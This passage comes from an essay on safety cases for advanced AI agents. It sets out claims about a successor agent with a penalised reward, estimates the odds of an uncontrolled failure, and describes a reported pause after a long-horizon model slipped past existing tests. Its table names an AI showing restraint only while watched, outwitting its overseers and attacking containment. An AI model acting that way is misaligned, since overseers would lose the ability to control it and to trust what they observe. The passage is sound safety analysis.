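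| The successor acts on the penalised reward | Internal experiments, tests it can't recognise | Restraint that depends on being watched |
| The penalty strength suits the successor's plans | Tuning that starts high, with a measured safety margin | A harmful plan with little more impact than useful work |
| People can stop the successor if another claim fails | Attacks on the containment by strong models | A successor that can outwit its overseers |

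If the first four claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four hold is 0.66. If people could stop a failed agent 95% of the time, the chance of an uncontrolled failure would be about 1.7%. If they could stop it only 10% of the time, as might be true of a superintelligent agent, the chance would be about 31%. Engels and colleagues cite the American limit for severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core, which is less than one chance in 10,000 a year. Even if the four claims were independent and each had a probability of 99%, the chance of an uncontrolled failure by an agent that people could stop only 10% of the time would be several hundred times that limit.

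A safety case can be more convincing if it covers less. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a system that is only slightly better than people and does AI research inside a company. It argues that a single mistake by this system would do little harm, provided the surroundings are secure. The factory's engineers could similarly limit their case to the next agent, a closed simulation and one month's work. They could then use what they learned to write the case for the agent after that.

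Developers would have to write a new safety case for each more capable model, because the old evidence may no longer apply. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for long periods, which failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

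thezvi doubts that even a complete version of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence, and worries about relying on lists of known risks. That objection applies with equal force to the table above. Its first claim covers every plan the successor could find, and the evidence for it comes mostly from loopholes that people, or systems they can still check, were able to think of. The engineers could strengthen the case by setting out beforehand which results would make them stop, such as a single unexplained loophole or a prediction that fails by more than a stated amount. If the penalty then survived several levels without triggering any of those conditions, they would have a real reason to move further down the first table, though none of the methods now available would get them to its last row.
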